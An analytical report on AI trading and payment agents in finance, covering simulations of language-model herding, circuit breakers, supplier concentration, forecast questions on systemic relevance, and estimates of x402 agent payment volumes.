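*Ex Machina*, a 2026 ECB paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with an older kind of AI in a simulated mutual fund. The fund had 50 investors, 30 of whom could choose to withdraw early. Investors who left received the current value of their share, while those who stayed earned a return that depended on the quality of the fund's investments and on how many others left. Withdrawals reduced that return because the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it paid out. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, everyone should leave if quality is below 0.5, and nobody should leave if it is above 0.77. In between, it makes sense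 to leave if enough others do.

One group of investors used Q-learning, in which a program learns from the rewards of repeated trials (here, 500,000). The other used DeepSeek's R1 language model, with a separate copy for each investor. The Q-learners acted together, switching from leaving to staying at a quality of about 0.56. When the researchers added a risk that the fund would default and pay nothing, occasional losses taught the Q-learners to avoid staying. They then left in large numbers at quality levels up to about 0.85, well inside the range where leaving made them poorer.

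The language models calculated the expected return and barely reacted to the default risk. In the middle range, however, some left and others stayed, because identical copies with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Funds that share a model will therefore not necessarily act alike when a problem has several defensible answers. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects, the copies reasoned alike and behaved much as economic theory predicts.

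But each language-model investor decided only once, without seeing what the others did. In Fu and colleagues' bank-run simulation, the models could watch their bank weaken from round to round, and most of the banks failed. Traders can similarly watch prices fall, so the calmer mutual fund result may not hold in a market.

All these simulations simplify the part of a market that failed in 2010. The market maker in Ross and colleagues' simulation always quotes prices with the same narrow gap between buying and selling, whereas many real market makers stopped quoting. In a simulation with only one asset, losses can't force a fund to sell something else. Researchers also have to choose how far a given sale moves the price, and the depth of a simulated crash depends heavily on that choice. They can use simulations to identify which features of agents make a sell-off worse, but not to estimate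 how likely a sell-off is or how many agents it would take.

### Whether language models herd less than people

Federal Reserve economists have evidence that points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Participants traded an asset that turned out to be worth 0 or 100. Each had a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. The models fully followed their own hints in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where there might be no news and the asset might still be worth its starting price of 50, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never copied the crowd in either version, while the professionals did so in about 5% of decisions in the first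 and 6% in the second.

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In the second version, following the crowd was often profitable because earlier trades revealed other traders' hints, but the models mostly ignored this. In one session, after four purchases and one sale had taken the price to 62, a model valued the asset at 70 if its own hint was good and 30 if it was bad. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. In a later version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that when they told the models that following the crowd was the profitable choice, the models followed it in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. The professionals had no such guidance, so their 6% isn't comparable with the models' 47%. Still, firms will want the higher profit, and the trading agents they deploy may behave more like the instructed models.

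The experiment also tests only the strict kind of herding. Each trader's hint was independent of the others', so the experiment did not include the common news that worries regulators. Hansen and Lee say their study does not cover the danger of many firms using the same models. Liu's *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference response to the paper, points out that almost all the information available to AI is public. It is unclear what private knowledge a real trading agent would rely on instead of following the crowd. The human results also date from before 2009, and the models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old.

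Later studies found more human-like biases in the models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated market expected recent price trends to continue. They also showed the disposition effect, the human habit of selling winners too early and holding on to losers. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that it is hard to predict whether a market with such traders will develop a price bubble. Bini and Jin (2026) ran psychological and economic experiments on the main model families. Larger or more advanced models gave more human answers in tasks about preferences, while the most advanced models were often rational in tasks about beliefs. An agent could therefore judge news correctly and still share people's aversion to losses.

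Hansen and Lee's finding is a fair reason to expect fewer bubbles that grow because traders imitate each other. It is only weak evidence against agents all reacting to the same news at once, which is the greater worry for a forecast of sudden crashes. Evidence from live trading could settle the question, but there is almost none. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found that none of the studies it reviewed applied the standard measures of herding to agents in live markets.

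Project Logos may at least improve the simulations. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners, who include the Bundesbank, will compare language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out what makes the agents' decisions correlated and whether stress amplifies the correlation. The BIS also plans to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that its simulation work could examine whether developers should build public policy aims into the goals they give agents.

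### Stopping agents when prices fall

Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp falls, and US regulators tightened the rules for them after 2010. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that work whatever kind of AI is trading. Their plain-language summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), suggests using them to curb excessive withdrawals by investors during market turmoil. They base this advice on the problem they found in their experiments, which did not test a circuit breaker.

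Wang and Saxena simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to large individual shares, and it did not start in any of 300 runs in which a false headline reached the agents. This is probably because each agent sold everything in one order at almost the same time, while the real rule takes effect only after a share has been stuck at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds. Two controls outside the language model did work: hard limits on losses, and an automatic order freeze that did not wait for the model to respond. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes such a freeze. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of those enforces a loss or position limit outside the model, though brokers may well add their own limits.

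A market-wide halt that applied only to agents would be harder to get right. It would remove buying agents along with selling ones, and could deepen a fall if the agents had good information and the people did not. Regulators would also need to know which orders came from agents. Anand and colleagues want firms to report what types of AI they use and how they trained them, which would be a first step.

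### Suppliers that many firms share

An outage at an AI supplier would stop many agents at once, leaving funds with positions that no agent was monitoring. Market-making firms that relied on the service would have to stop quoting prices, as many automated firms did during the 2010 flash crash.

A flaw could be worse than an outage because the agents would keep trading. In August 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent a flood of unintended orders to the market and cost the firm more than $400m in about 45 minutes. The fault was in one firm's system, and its shareholders bore most of the loss. But if a model developer released an update that made agents misread a common kind of company announcement, all its customers' agents could make the same mistake on the same day.

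An outage at one supplier can disrupt many financial firms at once. In October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions, in Virginia, disrupted services for hours at Coinbase, Robinhood, several British banks and many other companies. It did not become a systemic event, but it might have if it had happened during a market sell-off while AI agents were managing large positions through the same region.

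Surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA show that AI supply quickly became more concentrated. The top three model suppliers made up 18% of all the model suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers named in 2024. The share of AI uses that firms got from outside suppliers also rose over this period, from 17% to a third. Firms gave these figures before agents became common. The concentration figures also count how often firms name a supplier, so a model that summarises emails counts as much as one that places trades.

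A firm can protect itself against an outage by arranging a second supplier, but this works less well if most of its rivals switch to the same backup at the same time. A second supplier is also less useful against herding if Ross and colleagues are right that capable models behave alike whoever makes them. Many firms have not prepared for the simpler task of switching off a faulty model. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either an off switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

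Regulators have started to supervise the suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The UK has had similar powers since it finalised its rules in late 2024, but the Bank of England said in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told Parliament the government expected to make its first designations in 2026. She would not say which companies it was considering.

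## Defining the event to be forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a bank analyst puts the chance that AI agents become systemically relevant by the end of 2030 at 70%, and a payments lawyer puts it at 15%. Four years later, agents initiate €12bn of retail payments a day in the euro area. An ECB official has warned in a speech that agents could become a systemic risk. A mid-sized bank has lost a fifth of its deposits over a weekend, and its supervisor reports that customers' software may have sped up the withdrawals.

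The analyst claims to have been right, because €12bn is a lot of money, an official used the word "systemic" and a bank nearly failed. The lawyer replies that €12bn is a small part of all euro payments, that the official was talking about the future, and that the bank survived. They agree on every fact but can't settle the argument, because agents are systemically relevant if they *could* cause or worsen a disruption, and nobody can observe what could have happened.

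Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, the analyst scores 0.09 and the lawyer 0.72. If it did not, the analyst scores 0.49 and the lawyer 0.02. Which of them scores better therefore depends on how the event's wording is interpreted.

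A forecast needs an observable event to stand in for systemic relevance. That event could be a quantity passing a threshold, a formal statement or action by an authority, or a financial shock in which investigators find that AI agents played a material part. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, the agents of a few dozen company treasurers could speed up a run on one bank long before agent payments reach any threshold, and agents could start a tenth of all card payments without worrying a central bank.

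### Counting what agents do

A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which the forecast event counts as having happened. Its main advantage is that a forecaster can watch the quantity approach it, perhaps years before any crisis. But the total money agents control, like their share of trading, doesn't show how similar the agents are, how much they borrow or where the money is. Agents that control £5bn across forty banks are much less worrying than agents that control £5bn at one weak bank.

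The people doing the counting may have reasons to count high or low. Firms already stretch the word "agentic" to cover older software, and a bank that fears extra supervision can describe agents' payments as customer-approved because the customer once ticked a box. The law doesn't yet settle what counts as approval. According to Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future-proof framework for payments* (2026), the UK government accepts that its payments rules were not designed for autonomous AI, and has asked whether existing concepts of consent and authentication still work. A change in the legal meaning of consent could suddenly move millions of payments into or out of a count.

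Counts are also easy to inflate. Someone with two agents could have them send a penny back and forth all day, at almost no cost if the payment system's fees are low.

### Thresholds already in law

EU lawmakers have already decided how large payment systems, stablecoins and technology suppliers must be to matter. The ECB's current rules for payment systems are in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), ESMA's *Article 43* sets out the stablecoin criteria, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) covers technology suppliers.

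| | Payment systems | Stablecoins | Technology suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than €10bn of euro payments a day | More than 10m holders; more than €5bn in issue or in reserve; more than 2.5m transactions and €500m a day | Serves at least 10% of the firms in a category, with at least 10% of its assets |
| Market share | 15% of euro payments in the EU, 5% of cross-border ones, or 75% in one euro country | No test | Covered by the size test |
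| Reach | Activity across five or more countries, making up at least 33% of its payments | International significance, with no number | Used by a global systemically important bank or several lesser ones, and by other systemic firms |
| Links and substitutes | Other financial infrastructure settles through it | Links with the financial system, with no number | At least 10% of firms in a category have no alternative or would find it very hard to switch |
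| Tests to pass | Two of four | Three of seven | All of these, then a review by supervisors |

The €10bn figure is a rough measure of how much money would be stuck if a payment system stopped. The other tests measure how hard the system would be to replace and how far the trouble would spread. A system has to pass two of the tests, so size alone is not enough, though the ECB's Governing Council can also add a system on its own judgement. A system normally loses its status only after failing two annual reviews in a row. The ECB's *Regulation on oversight requirements for systemically important payment systems* (2024 consultation draft) explains that this is meant to avoid frequent reclassification as business fluctuates. A threshold for agents needs similar protection against a single unusual month.

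The ECB's *Payment systems* currently lists five systems: T2, where banks settle large payments in central bank money; EURO1; STEP2-T; Mastercard's clearing system; and France's CORE. The list does not include RT1, an instant payment system, although savers' agents would use a system of that kind.

Agents have no equivalent of a system operator. They could start €10bn of payments a day across thirty systems without adding much to any one system, and an outage at one would stop only some of the payments. The €10bn figure therefore makes sense for agents only as a total across all systems, and even then it overstates the danger unless many agents share a model or react to the same signals.

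When several companies issue the same stablecoin, regulators combine their figures before applying the law's tests, and a forecaster can likewise combine agents from different suppliers. The law also tests both the number of transactions and their total value. A token that only just passed both tests would have an average transaction of €200, so a large number of one-cent payments between agents would not pass. These criteria also apply to tokens tied to a single currency, which agents are more likely to use. For most tokens that qualify, supervision of the issuer moves from the national authority to the European Banking Authority, according to ESMA's *Article 56*.

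The stablecoin numbers are much lower than the ECB's because they are meant for a different risk. Recital 59 of the law links significance to a large customer base, a high market value or a large number of transactions (Springlex, 2023). Holders of a widely used token might all ask for their money back at once. An agent's owner usually has no claim on the agent's supplier, so 10 million agent users would not pose the same danger as 10 million holders of one token.

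The supplier tests come closest to capturing the danger of shared models. The regulation's recitals tie them to how one provider's large-scale failure would affect the financial firms that rely on it. If agents built on one company's model ran important functions at a tenth of EU banks, and those banks held a tenth of EU bank assets, the company would meet the size test.

EU supervisors identify critical technology providers from registers that financial firms keep of their own technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. If a million savers connect agents to their bank accounts, their contracts are with the AI company, so those contracts don't appear in any bank's register. Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) argues that some providers missing from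 the first list could have met the criteria, and points to a global outage on the day the list came out.

None of these rules covers deposits that agents control. The 10% figure used for suppliers could reasonably be applied to uninsured deposits at a single bank, because delegation on that scale would have made the first day of Silicon Valley Bank's run noticeably worse.

### Wholesale and retail totals

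A threshold of €10bn a day means little without a total to compare it with. The Bank of England's annual report on financial market infrastructure (2026) puts payments through the main UK systems at more than £400bn a day. That total covers CHAPS, the high-value system, as well as Bacs, Faster Payments, the LINK cash machine network, Visa Europe and Mastercard Europe. CHAPS probably accounts for more than four-fifths of it, which would leave about £50bn for retail payments such as salaries, bills, transfers and shopping. On that estimate, 1% of the total is £4bn, or about 8% of retail payments. A forecast that agents will reach "1% of UK payments" could therefore describe modest use by company treasurers or a major change in how people shop.

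In the EU, non-cash retail payments came to about €665bn a day in 2025, compared with roughly €1.8tn a day of wholesale payments, mostly through T2, according to The Asset's *Non-banks now in the central bank payments tent*. The ECB's €10bn is about 1.5% of the retail total and 0.6% of the wholesale total. "Retail" includes bank transfers between companies, so it is much broader than shopping.

Counting payments instead of adding up their value would almost entirely miss agents that manage company cash. The ECB reports that T2 handled 431,067 euro payments a day in 2025, which implies an average of about €4m each. TIPS, the central banks' instant payment system, handled 2.47 billion in the year, or nearly 7 million a day. The number of TIPS payments also rose by 82.5% in a year, helped by a new EU law on instant payments and by Denmark's move to the system. A threshold set as a share of instant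 payments would therefore have become much harder to reach in 2025 for reasons unrelated to agents. A fixed sum in euros avoids that problem, though inflation slowly makes it easier to reach.

A threshold for average daily payments needs to specify which days count. If agents started €3tn of payments in a year, the average would be €8.2bn over 365 calendar days and about €11.8bn over the 255 or so days on which large-value payment systems open. The choice of days would therefore determine whether a €10bn threshold was met.

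### Waiting for an authority

An authority can weigh factors that a total leaves out, such as how similar the agents are and whether anything could replace them. UK recognition of payment systems works this way. Under Part 5 of the Banking Act 2009, the Treasury may recognise a system only if a fault or disruption would be likely to threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, or to have serious consequences across the country. The Treasury must consider the number and value of the system's transactions, now and in the future, the nature of those transactions, whether other systems could handle them, the system's links to other systems and whether the Bank of England uses it. The Act sets no minimum for any of these factors.

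The lack of a number is deliberate. In its joint approach with the FCA to stablecoins, the Bank of England (2026) explains that the same amount of activity can matter more or less depending on its use, for example in crypto trading or in everyday payments, and this is also true of agents. The Treasury can also recognise a stablecoin issuer as "systemic at launch", when it has few or no customers. A forecaster who treated recognition as proof of scale would then record a yes years too early. Travers Smith's *Does the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street protect too much* reports that much of the feedback on the Bank's plans asked for more information about when a stablecoin becomes systemic. Forecasters will presumably find this at least as hard to judge as the companies affected.

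Official status can also change for administrative reasons. The Treasury removed CHAPS from the list of recognised systems in 2017, when the Bank of England took over running it. The Bank still supervises CHAPS to the same standard, but anyone counting recognised systems to measure systemic importance would have dropped the country's largest one from the count.

The US test for whether a company poses a systemic risk may soon change. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or activities could threaten financial stability. In March 2026, the FSOC proposed replacing its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). The proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would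 have the FSOC first address risky activities across an industry. It would designate a company for supervision only if that failed, and only after weighing costs against benefits and assessing how likely the company was to get into serious difficulty, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

An approach based on activities suits agents because no single company runs them all. But it makes designation a poor event to forecast, because the council could address agents thoroughly without designating anyone. The council's last remaining non-bank designation ended in 2018. The standard for designation has also changed with administrations. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) covered the 2023 process, which the council had already proposed to replace when the audit was published in July 2026.

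Industry can influence such decisions openly. The Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and noted that it had long pressed for an activities-based approach. AI companies could do the same. An authority may also have its own reasons to speak early, such as to win new powers, or late, such as to avoid alarming depositors.

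Statements are weaker evidence than legal acts, and loosely worded questions about them can give misleading results. A question asked in early 2025 about whether the Bank of England would call AI a risk to financial stability by the end of the year would have resolved yes. That December, the Bank published its Financial Policy Committee's judgement that the shares of AI-focused companies looked stretched and that losses on loans to them could increase financial stability risks. But that judgement was about share prices and debt, not agents that move money.

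### Waiting for something to break

A stress event is closest to what people fear, but it takes the longest to confirm and gives no warning. Agents could make the system fragile for years without a shock to reveal it, or a central bank could contain a shock so quickly that nobody investigates it.

Investigators also have to determine what the agents contributed. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that authorities often rely on general data about operational incidents, in which AI-specific events can be hard to identify, and that few collect data on market movements linked to AI. US regulators took nearly five months to report on the 2010 flash crash, and their report left out Sarao's trading.

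Even with perfect records, a "material" role for agents in a bank run could mean that they moved a large share of the money or that they caused a large share of the outflow. Suppose agents control a tenth of the uninsured deposits at a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, and 30% of all its deposits leave in a day. On the assumptions used earlier for such a run, agents move about a quarter of the money that leaves. They add only about a sixth of the outflow, because some of their owners would have withdrawn by hand. Investigators could calculate the share moved from transaction records, but the share added depends on a guess about what the owners would have done. A resolution criterion, the rule set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true, should therefore use money moved.

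Banks and agent suppliers hold the logs that investigators would need, and can keep them short or incomplete. A bank's managers and its supervisors might both prefer to blame software for a failure that had more to do with bad loans, while an AI company would prefer investigators to blame the loans.

### Three questions that can be scored

The first question uses a threshold, and it borrows the ECB's €10bn as a total across all systems.

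**Will delegated agents start euro retail payments worth more than €10bn a day, on average, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2030?** Retail payments are card payments, credit transfers, direct debits and e-money payments. The data will come from payment statistics published by the ECB or euro-area central banks or, if these do not cover agents, from audited figures published by payment system operators and card schemes. Figures must be published by 30 September 2031. The answer is yes if a year's total, divided by the number of calendar days, exceeds €10bn in one source or across several that do not overlap. The total excludes payments that a person approved one by one and payments between accounts with the same owner. The answer is no if figures covering at least half of euro retail payments by value show a lower average in every year. Otherwise the question is void.

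Agent payments are still far below this threshold. The void clause exists because statisticians may never count agent payments separately, and a missing statistic is not evidence of low use. The ownership rule stops people from inflating the total by moving money between their own accounts, although two people working together could still inflate it. The rule also excludes savings transfers, which need a separate question about deposits.

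If the event is an official act, the Financial Policy Committee is a good choice because it regularly publishes a record of its decisions and its formal measures have names.

> **Will the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee make a formal Recommendation or Direction about AI agents between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029?** The question resolves yes if the Committee's published Record of a meeting held in that period identifies a new measure as a Recommendation or Direction and gives as a reason the risk from AI software that can pay, move deposits or trade without a person approving each action. Measures about AI companies' shares or debt, cyberattacks or AI that only gives advice do not count, nor do speeches, warnings or requests for further work. Otherwise the question resolves no.

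The Committee has already asked for further work on agents, so a question that counted such requests would resolve yes too easily. The stricter version can still mislead, because the Committee might act early and stop agents from becoming dangerous. The question would then resolve yes even though the risk never grew.

The stress question needs minimum sizes for the event as well as a rule for blame.

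**Will delegated agents play a material part in a financial stress event in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031?** A stress event occurs if a bank with assets above $50bn loses at least 15% of its deposits within three calendar days; a fall in share prices triggers a market-wide trading halt in the United States; or a payment system on the ECB's systemic list, or under Bank of England supervision, cannot process payments for four hours in a row. The question resolves yes if one of these events occurs and a report by a central bank, financial regulator or official inquiry, published by 31 December 2033, finds that agents started at least a tenth of the withdrawals, sales or blocked payments by value, or names agents as a main cause. A statement that they "may have" contributed is not enough. Otherwise the question resolves no.

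The run on Silicon Valley Bank would have met the size limits. The 2010 flash crash would have too, since US share prices briefly fell by more than the 7% that now triggers a market-wide halt. Knight Capital's software fault in 2012 would not have met them, which seems right. The limits would still exclude a run on several small banks at once, so a forecaster who worries about that should add a limit based on the combined total.

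In the 2030 scenario with the analyst and the lawyer, the payments question resolves yes if someone has published the €12bn figure in a form that qualifies. The official's speech does not affect the question about the Committee. The bank run is large enough if the bank had more than $50bn in assets, but the supervisor's "may have" is too weak to resolve the stress question. That question stays open until the end of 2033, when it resolves no unless another report reaches a firmer conclusion.

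## Measuring how much money agents move

We can tell whether agents start €10bn of retail payments a day only if someone counts their payments separately. So far, outsiders can do this only for payments on public blockchains. Among recent estimates that try to exclude fake payments, the highest is about $1m a day and the most careful is a few hundred dollars a day. Card networks and payment apps probably handle most purchases that involve an AI tool, but they publish far less data.

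### How an agent pays

If someone asks an agent to buy shoes for under £80, the agent could pay by card. Visa and Mastercard issue tokens, which are stand-in card numbers that the network can tie to one agent and restrict to certain amounts or shops. The shop receives an ordinary card payment.

The runner could instead buy the shoes inside a chat with an AI assistant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects assistants to shops. The assistant finds the shoes and fills in the order, but the runner confirms it, so this is not an agent payment.

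Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles permission and leaves the payment to a card or a stablecoin. The runner signs a mandate, a digital instruction that sets out what the agent may buy. A runner who is present can sign for one particular basket. For a runner who is away, the mandate can set a price ceiling, a time window and a list of permitted actions, so that the agent can buy when the price drops (CryptoSlate, *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*). Only the second kind of mandate creates a delegated agent. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* warns that a malicious web page can mislead the agent before it pays, so a purchase with a valid signature may still not be what the runner wanted.

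x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) are mainly for software that buys from other software, such as an agent that needs a database search or some computing time. These purchases often cost a few cents or less, and a fixed card fee would exceed the price. x402 came from the crypto exchange Coinbase in May 2025 and settles in stablecoins. MPP, which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo launched in March 2026, can use stablecoins or cards. It also offers sessions, in which the agent receives a spending limit at the start and can then pay thousands of times, with one blockchain transaction to open the session and one to settle it.

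Every x402 payment leaves a public record. An MPP session leaves a public record of the total but not of each payment, and MPP card payments leave no public record. Records of card tokens, ACP purchases and AP2 mandates stay with the companies involved unless the agent pays in stablecoins.

### One x402 payment

A sales team's agent needs the text of a web page. Firecrawl, a web-scraping service, charges $0.01 for this, according to Levine in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The agent sends a request to Firecrawl's server. The server replies with a price, a payment address and the code 402, "Payment Required", which web engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and the agent resends the request with the signature attached. An intermediary such as Coinbase, called a facilitator,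 checks the signature, posts the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then sends the text. The exchange takes about a second.

Anyone can look up the transfer and see the two wallet addresses, the amount, the time and which facilitator posted it. But the record doesn't show who owns the wallets, whether the text arrived, or whether an AI model or a short script requested it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the payment looks like any other signed USDC transfer on the blockchain. Analysts therefore usually count signed transfers that known facilitators posted, so their totals depend on which facilitators they list.

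An x402 payment doesn't prove that a person gave up control either. Base, Coinbase's blockchain, introduced a tool in May 2026 that lets agents propose x402 payments, but CryptoSlate reports that the user has to approve each one in their wallet.

### Three screens and two tests

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, is the most useful attempt to separate agents' payments from other payments. Hodge found about $52.7m in 198.9m x402 payments since May 2025 on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. After three screens, $25.62m was left.

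The first screen removes wallets that pay themselves. This excludes hardly any real purchases, but it does exclude tests by people who may become customers. Chainalysis, another analytics firm, found that some users start by sending money to themselves, and that the share who went on to pay someone else rose fourfold in six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Anyone can get around this screen by using a second wallet.

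The second screen removes bulk flows from one or two payers. A seller that gets all its money from one wallet may be paying itself, or may have one large customer. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found a wallet on Base that made 13.2m payments to one address in 52 days, about three a second, at roughly 0.7 cents each. The wallet could belong to an AI agent, a script or the seller. Hodge's screen would presumably drop these payments. It would also drop payments from a company's agent that sent one supplier millions of dollars, which is a serious gap for studying systemic risk.

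The third screen removes sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, so it drops many new and specialist businesses. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, and that fewer than 6% of sellers who received a payment in July received another in August.

Some fake trade could pass all three. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. In one case, a single funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6m payments to one address. About 98% of the $415,765 that the address received went back to the funder. No wallet had to pay itself, and the address had hundreds of apparent buyers.

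Hodge then applied two tests to the $25.62m to estimate how much of it came from agents. The permissive test counts a payer if a facilitator posted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the payer either bought from more than one seller or appears in ERC-8004, a public registry of agents. The permissive test attributes 7.5% of the money (about $1.9m) to agents, and the strict test 0.6% (about $0.15m). Over the study's roughly 16 months, the strict total averages a little under $10,000 a month, within Hodge's estimate of $5,000–11,000.

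Hodge requires varied amounts because he assumes a real agent tries several services, while a script calls the same one at the same price. He acknowledges that this may exclude agents that do a single job. The one-dollar limit matters more for a forecast of systemic risk, because an agent that paid $5,000 invoices would fail even the permissive test. The $1.9m is therefore an estimate for small payments and can't serve as an upper bound on all the money agents move.

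Scripts can pass the tests too. A script that buys metered computing pays a different amount each time, and the busy wallet on Base paid 183,820 different prices. Registration is weak evidence of activity. BNB Chain, another blockchain, hosts 61.7% of the agents in the ERC-8004 registry but had only $15 of agent payments in July 2026, according to Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026).

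### Why other totals are higher

Several other organisations count x402 payments. Visa commissioned a study with the data firm Artemis, and Sandmark uses later Artemis data. Merit Systems, which sells agent payment tools, runs the tracking site x402scan and gives its totals in *x402* (2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports Chainalysis's figures.

| Source | Period | What the total covers | Payments | Value |
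|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Known facilitators on three blockchains, before screening | 198.9m | $52.7m |
| Merit Systems | To 11 July 2026 | All payments on x402scan | 191.5m | $52.1m |
| FintecDaily, from Chainalysis | To September 2026 | Base, Solana and other blockchains | More than 165m | More than $50m |
| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Payments left after removing suspected fakes and tests | 109.6m | $15.0m |
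| Sandmark, from Artemis | October 2025 to July 2026 | All agent payment protocols, before removing suspected fakes | 215.6m | $96.2m |
| Sandmark, from Artemis | October 2025 to July 2026 | The same, after removing them | 144.6m | $59.8m |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base only, before removing fakes | 136.7m | $44.1m |
| Bitquery | August 2026 only | Every signed USDC payment on five blockchains | 18.3m | $2.59bn |

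The largest figure, from Bitquery, has the least to do with agents because it counts all payments that use the same kind of signature as x402, whoever posted them. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value. Bitquery also says that agents on Base and Polygon together moved about $57,000 in August, but elsewhere it gives the same figure for one-cent payments on Polygon alone.

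Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate activity, explains much of the remaining gap. Inflated activity can help because some websites rank services by number of payments, and the price of some crypto tokens depends on how busy the network is. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7m payments on Base for about $356,000 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators would pay those fees.

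The usual signs of wash trading don't work well here because real agents also run automatically, pay the same tiny sums repeatedly and draw on one central account. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money left the payer's group of wallets. They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because the money went back to the same wallet or never left a closed group, and that another 64% took place within linked groups. The 64% may include real customers of a company that manages wallets for them. Only $188,000 demonstrably reached an independent service in Coinbase's public catalogue, and up to $20.3m might have been genuine. The lower figure is close to Hodge's strict estimate only by coincidence, because Ling and colleagues were looking for independent buyers of any kind, including scripts.

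According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, Artemis also filters out suspected wash trading but keeps its rules secret so that wash traders can't evade them. Outsiders therefore can't check why it removes a payment.

Some disputes come from mixing cumulative and monthly counts. Merit Systems' *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports 185.9m payments up to 1 July, of which only 13.5m took place in the previous 30 days. Because a cumulative total can't fall, it can hide a drop in monthly payments.

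Old monthly figures can also mislead. On 7 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that agents had made $24m of payments in 30 days, citing the protocol's own site, x402.org. Levine, a partner at the crypto investor a16z, found about $3m for the same period in data from the analytics firm Allium, and $1.6m after Artemis's filter. Armani (2026), in *Dune Digest 051*, put the daily total that month at $30,000–50,000, which suggests a monthly total of no more than $1.5m. In July, OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security firm, still gave totals of $24m and 75m payments for "a recent 30-day period". Merit counted less than a fifth as many payments in the 30 days to 1 July. The x402.org figures appear to date from late 2025, when Base alone handled 64m payments in November.

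Most of the counts don't try to separate AI agents from scripts. Merit describes every x402 payment as an agent's, and Dune documents its own payments data as covering "AI agents and automated services". The counts also differ in coverage. Hodge includes three blockchains but not the XRP Ledger, which had 8m x402 payments in a single month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026).

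### The peak of late 2025

In the busiest week of November 2025, x402 handled 20.1m transfers worth just over $10m. The busiest week of 2026 up to late August had 8.7m transfers worth $367,950, according to Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026). The number of transfers fell by 57% and their value by more than 96%. Artemis's filtered figures show a smaller fall in value, from $5.15m in November to $1.19m in May, according to CryptoSlate.

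Much of the peak had little to do with agents buying things. In October, a crypto token called PING went on sale through x402, and speculators made many small payments to get it. In November, three wallets paid themselves 27m times on Base, and all stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. Meanwhile, the number of different payers on Base fell from 175,000 in October to 47,000 in December. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and volume dropped sharply. Ling and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop came from the fee, because several groups of linked wallets were also winding down that month.

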